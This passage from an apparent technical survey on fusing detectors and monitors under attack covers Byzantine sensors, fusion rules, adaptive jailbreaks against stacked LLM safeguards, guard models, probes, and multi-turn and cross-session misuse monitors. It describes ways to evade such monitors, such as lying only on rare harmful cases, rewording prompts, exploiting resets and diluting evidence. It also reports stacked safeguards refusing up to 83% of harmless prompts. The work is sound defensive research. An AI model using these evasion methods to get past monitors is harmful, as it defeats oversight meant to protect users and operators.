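Sensors that suppress every alarm but never invent one have a = 0 and b = 1, so the difference disappears only when α reaches 1. An attacker who can influence detectors only through their own requests can't change the reports on other people's harmless cases. If the bad detectors stay silent on the attacker's cases and report honestly on the rest, the alarm rates become equal when (1 − α)d = f, which takes 89% of the detectors at the rates above. The limit of one half is therefore more relevant when an attacker has taken over detectors than when the attacker has only fooled them.

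### Identifying the bad reporters

If the same sensors report on many cases, the fusion centre can look for those that behave oddly. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes a simple method in which the centre takes a provisional vote on each case and counts how often each sensor's report matches the result. It then removes the sensors with low counts and decides all the cases again. In one earlier study that the thesis reviews, this kind of method identified over 95% of attackers and removed almost no honest sensors, as long as attackers made up less than 40% of the network.

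The provisional decisions become unreliable as the number of attackers approaches half. Another method compares each sensor with the known statistics of honest sensors instead of with the majority, so it can work even when most sensors are bad. For example, suppose 1% of cases are harmful and an honest detector catches 90% of them with a 1% false positive rate. It then raises an alarm in about 2% of all cases, while a detector that reverses every report does so in about 98%.

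This fails when honest and dishonest reports look alike. According to the thesis, that happens if both situations are equally common, honest sensors make both kinds of error equally often, and dishonest sensors reverse their reports. Both kinds of sensor then raise an alarm half the time.

A more careful attacker can exploit the rarity of harm by having a bad detector lie only about harmful cases. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, the detector's overall alarm rate would fall from 1.009% to 1.000%, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, and it would still agree with the majority almost all the time. The thesis describes a related strategy in which the attacker estimates how suspicious it looks and reports honestly until the suspicion has faded. Reputation scores are therefore better at finding detectors that lie often than those that lie only about the rare harmful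 cases. The operator could compare detectors on harmful cases by inserting known attacks as tests, provided that a bad detector can't recognise them.

### What each fusion rule tolerates

A median is an alternative to a sum that a few extreme values can't move far. With five detectors, the median is the third-highest score, so applying a threshold to it is the same as a 3-of-5 vote in which each detector uses that threshold. A trimmed mean is a compromise that drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest.

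The next table compares these rules on the five independent detectors from the start of the section, each with a 1% false positive rate. A fooled detector returns a score typical of harmless input. The attacker sets a falsified detector's score as low as possible. The figures for the trimmed mean are approximate.

| Rule | All working | Two fooled | Three fooled | One falsified | Two falsified | Three falsified |
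|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 98% | 64% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trimmed mean | 97% | 61% | 24% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Median (3-of-5 vote) | 92% | 55% | 18% | 78% | 46% | 0% |
| 2-of-5 vote | 88% | 61% | 36% | 77% | 59% | 32% |
| Maximum | 65% | 47% | 35% | 57% | 47% | 34% |

The sum detects the most attacks when all the detectors work and when two are fooled, but one falsified score can defeat it completely. Setting a minimum for each score limits the damage. With a minimum of −3, the sum still detects 46% of attacks when one score is falsified, but almost none when two are. Fisher's rule already has a minimum, because a p-value of 1, the highest possible, adds zero to its total.

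The trimmed mean protects against one falsified detector and lowers detection by about one percentage point in normal operation. The median protects against two but lowers detection more, and it detects the fewest attacks of the five rules when three detectors are fooled. The 2-of-5 vote lowers detection by ten points in normal operation but still detects some attacks in every column. The maximum is the hardest rule to disable because one working detector can still raise the alarm, but it misses a third of attacks even when all the detectors work.

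These results assume that an attack normally raises all five scores. If an attack raises only one score, by 4, the maximum detects 87% of attacks and the sum detects 30%. The 2-of-5 vote detects 12%, the trimmed mean about 7% and the median 6%. Rules that ignore extreme scores discard a single high score even when it comes from the only detector that responded to the attack, because they treat it the same way as a falsified score.

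The same problem affects a method from biometrics that adjusts how many outlying scores are ignored. In *Towards anomaly detection for increased security in multibiometric systems*, Wild, Radu and colleagues (2014) reported that standard fusion rules are highly sensitive to fakes and proposed using the median to remove outliers. Their later version, in *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (2016), averages only the scores within a chosen distance of the median. A very large distance gives the ordinary mean, and a very small one gives the median.

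With a distance of 2, risk scores of 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 1.7 and −6 have a filtered mean of 2.0, because the rule drops the −6. The original sum rule triggers an alarm at a mean of about 1.04, so the filtered mean is well above the threshold, while the unfiltered mean of 0.4 is below it. But scores of 0.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0 and 6 have a filtered mean of 0, because the rule drops the one strong alarm. The method suits biometrics better, since a fake is meant to produce a high match score, which can stand out from the impostor's other scores. Wild and colleagues also add a separate measure of whether each sample comes from a live person, as further evidence of whether its score is reliable. Like the maximum rule, the method requires all scores to be on a common scale.

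An attacker may also want to cause false alarms, for instance to overwhelm analysts. In their 2014 framework, Biggio and colleagues call an attack that denies legitimate users access an availability violation. In a k-of-n vote, an attacker needs control of k detectors to force an alarm and n − k + 1 to prevent one. These numbers add up to n + 1, so raising k makes alarms harder to force but easier to prevent. With the maximum rule, one falsified detector can flag every harmless case. In the example above, one detector that always returns a very high score raises the false positive rate from 1% to 12% for the 2-of-5 vote, about 7% for the trimmed mean and 6% for the median.

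In *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors*, Ren, Yan and Mo (2017) studied the general trade-off between performance without an attacker and performance against the worst possible attacker. In their model, the attacker knows the fusion rule and can set the scores of a fixed group of sensors to anything. The operator knows how many sensors are in the group but not which ones. Ren, Yan and Mo treat that number as a design choice and warn that preparing for more bad sensors is likely to reduce performance in normal operation.

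Ren and colleagues also found an exception. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variances, as in the five-detector example, one rule can achieve the best possible performance both with and without an attacker. This result is about how fast errors disappear as the same sensors take more and more measurements of an unchanging situation. A system that judges a single request from five scores doesn't have those extra measurements, so it still has to trade some detection in normal operation for protection against falsified scores, as the table shows.

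## What adaptive tests of whole detector stacks show

The detection rates in the last table depend on how many detectors an attacker can defeat at once, which researchers can only learn by experiment. The most informative experiments are adaptive tests of the whole stack, in which researchers design attacks against all the detectors together. Adaptive tests are much rarer than tests that reuse attacks built for another system, and their results are usually worse for the defender.

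### Three weak detectors against altered images

An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to detect adversarial images, but attackers who knew about a detector could usually get past it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak detectors would produce a strong one. They took three detectors that other teams had designed separately and flagged an image if any one of them did. The attacker knew how all three worked.

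Protection was measured by how much the attacker had to change an image, calculated as the distance between the original and altered pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The necessary change averaged 0.11 with no detectors and 0.18 with all three, which is still too small for a person to see.

Images altered to fool one detector often fooled another, but how often depended on which detector they were made to fool. Two of the detectors were classifiers trained on altered images. The third checked whether an image's internal features looked like those of ordinary images. Images made to fool either classifier also fooled the third detector more than 90% of the time, while images made to fool the third detector fooled the classifiers only about 20% of the time. The third detector therefore added little protection against an attacker who had beaten one of the classifiers.

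He et al. also attacked two defences whose parts were meant to cover each other's weaknesses. One classifies an image along with two simplified copies and flags it if the answers differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy on handwritten digits against attacks that ignored the defence. The adaptive attack succeeded on every image tested. On digits, it had to change the images 23% more than to beat the stronger simplification alone.

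On colour photographs, beating the combination took a smaller change to the image than beating one of its parts alone (0.60 compared with 0.95). The attack on the part probably missed the smallest change that would work, because an image that beats the combination will nearly always beat the part too. Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs.

### Forged features in encrypted traffic

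Malware on an infected machine exchanges messages with its operator, mostly over encrypted connections. A detector can't read the encrypted messages, but it can use flow statistics, such as packet sizes and timing, and details of the handshake that sets up each connection. In *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026) tested how much combining these two kinds of data helps detection, using 17,577 connections from 62 recordings of real infections.

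The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged connections that are malicious and the share of malicious connections that are flagged. The best model using one view scored 0.856, and an average of four models covering both views scored 0.878. A perfect combiner, which is right whenever any of the four models is right, would have scored 0.887. A better fusion rule could therefore have added at most 0.009, because the models were wrong about the same 15% or so of connections.

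Nguyen-Huu and colleagues simulated an attack by replacing the features of malicious connections with those of randomly chosen harmless ones. When they forged the flow statistics, the performance of the model that used only those statistics fell from 0.856 to 0.077. A model trained on both flow statistics and a second view of the traffic could still detect some attacks when one view was forged, but its performance fell to about 0.07 when both were. Combining the views raised the number of features an attacker had to forge from 15 to 54. This makes evasion harder, since disguising traffic patterns makes a connection slower and less reliable, but it does not stop an attacker who is willing to accept those drawbacks.

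The forged features were perfect copies, which real malware might not manage while still working. The simulated attacker was otherwise weak, because it knew nothing about the model and could not search for the features that mattered most. The experiment is closer to the earlier calculations with fooled detectors than to a full adaptive test.

### Ensembles in intrusion detection

Many studies test an ensemble, a set of models that give a combined verdict, only on attacks built against another model. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used eight kinds of attack to alter records of malicious network traffic until they fooled one neural network, then tested the altered records on other detectors. Attack success is the share of altered records that a detector classed as normal.

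Even these borrowed attacks succeeded more than half the time against ordinary ensembles, which combined the models that were most accurate on unaltered traffic. The success rate was 60% under majority voting, 55% when the ensemble averaged the models' probabilities, and 52% when another model learned how to combine them. Against single models, the average success rate was 56% according to the paper's results section, though its abstract gives 41%. The best single models resisted the attacks better than the ensembles did.

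Adversarial training, which adds altered records to the training data, reduced the average attack success rate to 25%, and using it with an ensemble reduced the rate to 3%. Most of that improvement seems to come from the training and the choice of model. The best single model with adversarial training scored 0.95 on Alatawi's 0-to-1 index of accuracy and resistance to attack, compared with 0.98 for the ensemble.

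The averages combine very different results for individual attacks. Ordinary ensembles let through 98% of the records altered by one method and 9% of those altered by another. The 3% figure was measured on the same eight methods that supplied the training examples, so it is weak evidence of performance against a new attack or one aimed at the ensemble itself.

### Seven safeguards around a language model

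Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a much fuller test on seven safeguards for a language model:

- a filter that flags text the model finds improbable
- a statistic that flags unusual tokens, the units of text a model reads
- two probes, one on an early layer of the model and one on a middle layer
- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
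- a method that runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote

The protected model was Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 that is easy to talk into harmful answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it because nobody can measure whether safeguards fail together if they rarely fail. They used 100 harmful requests and an automated attack that took the safeguard into account, and ran everything three times. They then repeated the single-safeguard tests with an attack in which another language model reworded the requests. Attack success is the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

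| Safeguards in place | Success of first attack | Success of rewording attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Unusual-token statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal instruction | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
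| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| All except the guard | 57% | not reported | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | not reported | 83% |

The rewording attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts per request, so its lower success against most safeguards is expected. But it succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model, compared with 3% for the first attack, and having fewer attempts can't explain that. With no safeguard it succeeded 22% of the time, so the guard hardly reduced its success rate, although the two figures come from separate searches. The refusal instruction was the best defence against rewording but had been useless against the first attack, so a team that tested only one of these attacks would have kept the wrong safeguard for the other.

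The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the harmful requests in their original wording but none of the 300 prompts that the first attack had adapted to it. Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to steer a model's activations than its text, but that difficulty did not protect the probe here. These were simple probes on a small, old model, so a production system may well do better.

#### Three ways to measure failing together

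Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that researchers often treat as one:

- Shared vulnerability asks whether the same harmful requests can get past each safeguard when the attacker writes a new prompt for each one.
- Joint failure asks whether two safeguards miss the same prompt. The formula for the joint miss rate uses this quantity.
- Stack failure is the share of attacks that succeed against the assembled system.

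Whether each safeguard can be evaded on its own, whether the same prompts also evade the other safeguards, and whether the assembled system can be evaded are separate questions, and the answer to one does not determine the others. Two safeguards may both be vulnerable on every request, yet each might catch the prompts written to evade the other. Safeguards that rewrite a prompt can also make the assembled system behave differently from its parts.

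Alotaibi and Ahmed measured shared vulnerability as the correlation between safeguards, which ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 across the 15 pairs that did not include the guard. Independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model correlated at 0.620 on average. No safeguards were present in those runs, so this correlation reflects only which requests the attack tends to succeed on. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded this average, by at most 0.026, while the three comparisons between runs differed from one another by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no sign that any two of these safeguards share a weakness beyond what the attack produces by itself.

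Much of the correlation arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this difference cut the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, the 71% reduction mentioned earlier. The reduction was 48% with the rewording attack and 34% on Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily, so its size varies with the attack and the model.

To measure joint failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The guard blocked 786 of them. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so both passed on the unprotected model's answers. That is why their correlation was exactly 1, a value that would normally mean that two safeguards share every blind spot.

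A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but attack success barely changed because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. Running the same prompts with no safeguard reveals both problems.

#### The assembled stack

The first attack succeeded 2.3% of the time with all seven safeguards in place and 3.0% of the time with the guard alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Because the guard dominated the results, Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards without it.

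In separate tests, 47% of requests got past every one of those six safeguards, so the predicted success rate for an attack on the assembled stack was 47%. The actual rate was 57%. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so the stack did help, but by less than half as much as predicted. In attacks on four pairs of safeguards, the prediction was too low by 7 to 9 percentage points each time, and each pair let through at least as many attacks as its better member alone.

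Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the attack could also explain much of it. Suppose the prediction method were applied to two separate runs on the unprotected model, each with a 74% success rate, with a correlation of 0.620 between them. By the joint-miss formula, both runs would succeed on 67% of requests, so the method would predict 67% for a system whose true rate is 74%. That 7-point error is about the size of the gaps for the pairs. Either way, the prediction is too optimistic to rely on.

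Interactions between safeguards are a better explanation for the extra false refusals. The stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts instead of the predicted 60, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Nobody adapted the harmless prompts, and the gap was identical in all three runs, so chance in the attack can't be the cause. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, and the stack refused 398.

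The full stack raised false refusals from 26% with the guard alone to 83%, and its apparent reduction in attack success may not be real. The other safeguards might have helped more against the rewording attack, since the guard was weak against it, but there is no figure for the full stack under that attack.

The exact rates apply to two small models, single exchanges and one set of harmful requests. The automated grader of the answers changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated judgments and found fewer harmful answers than a human annotator did. Errors of that size could not explain the gap between 74% and 3%, but they could affect the small differences between the weaker safeguards.

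### Randomising or varying the detectors

One response to attackers who tailor inputs to a known stack is to make the stack unpredictable. A randomised ensemble does this by picking one of several classifiers at random for each input. In early results, randomised ensembles were about 15 percentage points more accurate under attack than a single classifier with adversarial training.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) showed that those gains came from a weak test. The test was adaptive in that it took the randomness into account, but its standard attack in effect targeted an average of the classifiers, and an input that fails against the average may still fool one of them. Under an attack suited to random selection, the ensemble was less robust than the single classifier it was meant to improve on.

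The following year Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when random selection helps. Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each of two classifiers. Let d be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but no single change fools both. Choosing between the two with equal probability lets the attacker succeed at a rate of

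½ (r₁ + r₂ − d)

This is lower than the better classifier's rate only if d is larger than the difference between r₁ and r₂. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better classifier.

For example, suppose that for the same 60% of attacks, an attacker can write a version that evades either one of two detectors. For 40% of all attacks, a single version evades both detectors, and for the other 20%, no single version does. Either detector alone misses 60% of attacks. Picking one at random for each attack misses 40% plus half of the 20%, or 50%. Running both and acting on either alarm misses only 40%, but uses more computing and raises more false alarms. Random selection therefore saves computing, but a defender with enough computing to run both detectors will miss fewer attacks by doing so.

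The 50% figure also applies only if the attacker gets one try. If the system picks a detector at random for each submission and nothing happens after an alarm, an attacker who resubmits the same version up to five times will succeed on about 59% of attacks, which removes almost all the benefit of randomness.

Choosing at random among k equally robust classifiers can at best divide the attacker's success rate by k, and only if no single change to an input fools two of them. The measured gains are much smaller. On a standard set of small photographs, a single network with adversarial training classified 42.0% of attacked images correctly, and a random choice among five specially trained networks classified 47.4% correctly. The theoretical limit for five networks as robust as the single one is about 88%. A random choice among four of the specially trained networks scored 46.4%, about the same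 as the 46.3% from averaging the outputs of four other networks trained for averaging, and used a quarter of the computing.

Moving target defences regularly change their models or how they combine them. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested several of these defences on Android and Windows malware. Attackers who did not know at first that the defence was changing still evaded detection at high rates. They could also work out how the defence produced its verdicts and, in some cases, its most important settings. Attacks designed for such defences raised evasion by up to 50% over earlier attacks.

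More favourable results come from tests that did not adapt the attack. *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (2021) calculated that ten randomly chosen malware detectors would catch 99.5% of samples altered to beat a different system, but the paper notes that the attack method would normally retrain against any new system. *Omni* (Shu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) built ensembles from models whose settings were far from those of the model an attacker would be expected to target. On malware and intrusion data, these ensembles worked better than random ensembles or adversarial training, but the attacks were aimed at the expected model and not at the ensemble. Both studies support varying detectors to defend against attackers who reuse old attacks, as many do.

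### Requirements for a sound test

A test of a detector stack has to attack the assembled system, with its real fusion rule and threshold. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports attacks on two similar safety classifiers, where the second monitors the first and disagreement raises an alarm. Attacks on one classifier carried over to the other in only 2 of 28 eligible cases, but attacks on both together drove both scores below 0.5 on 55% of prompts. A test that only checked whether existing attacks carried over would have made the pair look very safe.

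A low success rate is evidence of a good defence only if the attack is strong. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, using a varied set of attacks, and reporting how often the attack itself works. The simplest check is to run the attack with no detectors. If it rarely succeeds even then, its failure against the stack is weak evidence that the stack works. Testers should also report how much effort the attack used, because a stack that survives a short search may fail against a longer one.

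Tests need at least two different kinds of attack. The guard model's results were 3% on one kind and 19% on another, and more prompts of the first kind would have made the 3% more precise without revealing the weakness. The kinds should differ in how they disguise a harmful request, since two versions of one method may share the same limits.

Attacks that involve chance need to be run several times. On Llama-2, the first two runs against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.504, and every pair of safeguards had a lower one. A third run reduced the average correlation between runs to 0.304, and eight pairs of safeguards then exceeded it. Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and three runs on the same 100 requests provide less information than 300 different requests.

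Finally, the test has to run harmless traffic through the same assembled system at the same settings. In the study of encrypted traffic, averaging the models gave the highest F1, but the average caught no malicious connections when the threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate. The model trained on both views together had a lower F1 but caught 13.2% at that rate. The harmless cases should come from more than one source, and at least one source should resemble the traffic the system will handle in use. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, and it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones.

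Attack results alone are not enough to evaluate a detector stack. None of 300 attacks succeeded against the full stack on Llama-2, but the stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts in the two collections.

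## Weak signals spread over time

An attack can also unfold over a conversation or task. In a decomposition attack, for example, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. A detector that scores each message separately finds only weak evidence each time and doesn't carry it over to the next message.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) measures how weak the evidence is. It splits dangerous biology and cybersecurity questions into fragments, does the same with similar questions that models answer willingly, and tests how well a guard model can tell the two kinds of fragment apart. The guard model's AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Training on examples of the attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. Single messages therefore carry some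 evidence, and a system that remembers earlier messages can try to add it up.

### The ceiling of an average

An obvious way to score a conversation is to take a weighted average of its turns, perhaps giving recent turns more weight. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out a flaw in this. Let M be the highest score of any turn. No score sᵢ exceeds M, so for any non-negative weights

(Σ wᵢsᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ) ≤ (Σ wᵢM) / (Σ wᵢ) = M

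If no single turn reaches the threshold, the average can't reach it either, however long the attack lasts.

Suppose four turns each score 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7. Corll's weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last, so they add up to 6. The weighted average is (6 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.5, so the conversation passes. Forty such turns would also average 0.5 and pass.

Averages are still useful despite the ceiling. An average of 0.5 over forty turns is stronger evidence than a single 0.5, because chance variation has mostly cancelled out. To use that evidence, the system has to lower the threshold as the conversation gets longer. Stouffer's rule has the same effect because it divides the sum of z-scores by √n instead of n.

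### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's alternative is for a proxy, a program that sits between an application and a language model and checks messages without calling a model itself. The proxy searches each turn for text patterns in several categories. Attempts to change the model's role have a weight of 0.5, for instance, and claims that someone has authorised a request have a weight of 0.3. A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to 1. The conversation's score is

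peak + 0.45 × (share of turns that match) + 0.15 × (categories matched − 1) + bonuses

The peak is the highest score of any turn, and the category term can't go below zero. The formula adds 0.2 if scores rise steadily over at least three turns and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. It caps the total at 1, and the proxy blocks when the total reaches 0.7.

If the four turns that score 0.5 all match the same category, the total is 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, so the proxy blocks the conversation. If only one turn in four matches, with a score of 0.3, the total is 0.41 and the conversation passes.

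The share of matching turns is an average, so it has a ceiling too. A conversation in which all forty turns match still scores 0.95, and harmless turns lower the share. The score therefore depends on how densely suspicious turns occur, regardless of how long they continue. With a single category of weight 0.3 and no bonus, at least 89% of turns have to match before the proxy blocks.

Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations. It had a recall (the share of attacks caught) of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 1.20%. Nearly all the harmless conversations were real exchanges with ChatGPT, but Corll composed 579 of the 588 attacks from sentences in WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts, choosing sentences that fitted the formula's own categories. The test therefore shows how well the formula combines pattern matches, but gives little evidence of how often real attacks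 would produce those matches. Corll describes the test data as separate from the tuning data, but reports the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations for both, so it is unclear whether they were separate.

The result also depends heavily on the constant set to 0.45. In the tuning runs, raising it from 0.375 to 0.400 lifted recall from 77.4% to 89.8%. That change moves the score of a conversation in which every turn scores 0.3 from 0.675 to exactly 0.700, so a whole group of attacks crosses the threshold at once.

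Recall was 0% on two other collections, in which the attackers use innocuous language. Corll excluded them from the main results as outside the scope of pattern matching. If no turn matches a pattern, the peak and the share of matching turns are both zero, and no other way of combining the scores would reveal the attack.

A different detector may still find a signal. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin et al., 2026) used SafeMTData, one of the two collections on which the patterns failed, to test a detector that reads a language model's internal activations. After training on other conversations from the collection, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.915, with a false positive rate of 8.0%.

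### The cumulative sum

Yan and colleagues add up their detector's scores with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician Ewing Page published in 1954 as a way to notice a change in a series of measurements. It works as follows:

1. Start at zero.
2. After each turn, add the turn's score, x, and subtract a baseline, κ, which should be higher than a typical harmless score.
3. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
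4. Raise an alarm when the result reaches a threshold, A.

In one line, the update is

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − κ)

With a baseline of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.8, four turns that each score 0.5 bring the sum to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which raises the alarm on the fourth turn. A harmless turn that scores 0.1 lowers the sum by 0.2, so harmless activity doesn't pile up the way Splunk's risk points do. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long harmless opening can't offset later suspicious turns.

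CUSUM has two settings, one more than an average: a baseline that determines how suspicious a turn must be to count, and a threshold that determines how much evidence triggers an alarm. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case detection delay for a given average time between false alarms. The proof requires independent scores, known distributions before and after the change, and steps equal to the log-likelihood ratio. An adaptive adversary can change how attacks score, so the distribution after the change may not be known.

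Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises the mean to 1. The table gives approximate averages, assuming the sum is zero when the attack begins.

| Rule | Threshold | Harmless turns per false alarm | Turns needed to detect the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each turn alone | 2.75 | 340 | 25 |
| CUSUM, baseline 0.5 | 4 | 340 | 8 |
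| CUSUM, baseline 0.5 | 7 | 7,000 | 14 |
| CUSUM, baseline 0 | 4 | 27 | 5 |
| CUSUM, baseline 0 | 17.2 | 340 | 18 |

At the same rate of false alarms, CUSUM with a baseline of 0.5 detects the attack three times as fast as judging each turn alone. In the last two rows, the baseline equals the average harmless score. Harmless turns then no longer pull the sum down on average, so it often reaches a low threshold by chance alone.

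Yan and colleagues set their baseline this way, using the average log-odds in harmless conversations. They expect the sum to stay near zero when a conversation is harmless, which is doubtful for long sessions. The conversations in their main data set average only about five turns, so chance drift had little time to build up.

Their experiments also show that waiting for evidence delays alarms and misses more attacks, though it reduces false positives. The full system caught 88.7% of attacks with a false positive rate of 7.9%, and it first raised an alarm an average of 1.11 turns before the model complied. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8% and raised the alarm 1.49 turns ahead, but the false positive rate was 13.8%. Because the false positive rates differ, the comparison doesn't show whether CUSUM separates attacks from harmless conversations better than a stricter threshold. On average, the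 five guardrails in the study that judge each turn alone first raised an alarm after the model had complied.

### Averages, decay, windows and resets

An average over the whole conversation responds more slowly as the conversation gets longer. Suppose harmless turns score 0.1, suspicious turns score 0.5, and the system acts when the average reaches 0.3. After 20 harmless turns, it takes 20 suspicious turns to reach that average, and after 100 it takes 100. The CUSUM with a baseline of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.8 reaches its threshold after four suspicious turns in both cases.

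Averaging only the last five turns brings the number down to three. A decaying average, which keeps 80% of its old value at each turn and adds 20% of the new score, needs four. Both are weighted averages, so a steady score of 0.29 never triggers either one. CUSUM would accumulate that score with a baseline of 0.2, but not with a baseline of 0.3.

The rules also discount old evidence in different ways. A window drops it after a fixed number of turns, while the decaying average halves its weight about every three turns. In CUSUM, later harmless turns cancel earlier suspicious ones. The sum climbs steadily only if the average score during the attack, including harmless turns, is above the baseline.

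Resetting a running total partway through an attack can make the attack harder to detect. Suppose a system adds up the normal scores from the table in blocks of ten turns, resets after each block, and raises a false alarm in 3% of harmless blocks. It catches 90% of ten-turn attacks that fall within one block. If the reset comes halfway through the attack, the chance that at least one of the two blocks raises an alarm is only 62%. A system that resets whenever a user opens a new session has the same weakness, and the user can choose when to trigger the reset.

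Never resetting also makes false alarms more likely as a session gets longer. At a rate of one false alarm per 340 harmless turns, about a quarter of harmless 100-turn sessions would raise at least one. Raising the threshold from 4 to 7 reduces this to just over 1% but delays detection by an average of six turns. In an endless session, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. Sequential e-values limit the chance of ever raising one, but their accumulated evidence can shrink during a long harmless opening.

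The harmless sessions in a test should therefore be as long as the attacks. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) found that short, clean synthetic conversations made detectors look better than they were. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes a related problem in a set of 7,525 attacks capped at eight turns. Every failed attack ran for all eight turns, while successful ones averaged 3.3, so any score that grows with length would separate the two almost perfectly without measuring risk.

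### Monitors with and without memory

A system can also give an LLM judge the whole history instead of adding up scores. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares such monitors with one that reads only the agent's current message. The attacks were either harmful tasks that a user had split into parts or instructions planted in a tool result, such as an email. The table gives results for the paper's main monitor model, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless tasks. An alarm is on time if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that carries out the attacker's goal.

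| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks caught | Alarm on time | Planted instructions caught | Alarm on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Full history; the intent of all the tasks | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold | – |
| Full history; the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes picked from the history | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

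Memory helped with split tasks, where the monitor without memory had the lowest AUROC for all nine models that ran the first three designs. With planted instructions, the benefit depended on what the monitor judged. The harmless cases contained the same malicious text as the harmful ones, but the agent ignored it. A monitor that judged the overall content reacted to the text whether or not the agent ignored it, and its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

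The timing results are much weaker than the detection rates. Nearly all the badly timed alarms on split tasks came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. Pramod and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the test data. Fixing them in advance lowered the share of on-time alarms on split tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. The conversations are synthetic, and the model that wrote all the agent's messages and tool results also served as the main monitor.

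*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found similar timing problems in 16 mostly older models that read the growing history of 1,139 agent tasks. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped the agent at the right time and named the right risk in 40.7% of cases. It had also drafted the timing labels, which may have helped it, although people checked them. On average, 47% of interruptions were premature and under 1% were late. When Sun and colleagues replaced explicit hazard words with neutral ones, the open-weight models' early detection largely collapsed. A history contains more hazard words than a single message, so a monitor that relies on them may have more chances to stop too soon.

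### Choosing what to remember

A longer history can also make the evidence of an attack harder to find. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested three monitors on 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions. The first monitor judged each session separately, the second read the full log, and the third read a memory of at most 50 messages that a separate program had ranked as most significant. Azarafrooz then had a model reword the attacks so that as many sessions as possible looked harmless to the first monitor.

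| Monitor | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 |
| Selected memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 |

The full-log monitor caught five reworded attacks that the first monitor missed, but missed six that the first monitor caught. No log filled more than 15% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), so the misses weren't caused by text being cut off. Azarafrooz attributes them to dilution, in which many ordinary sessions obscure a few suspicious ones. The differences are suggestive at best, because the test used only 26 attacks and monitors from a single model family. The selected-memory monitor also raised false alarms on three of the 14 harmless cases designed to look suspicious.

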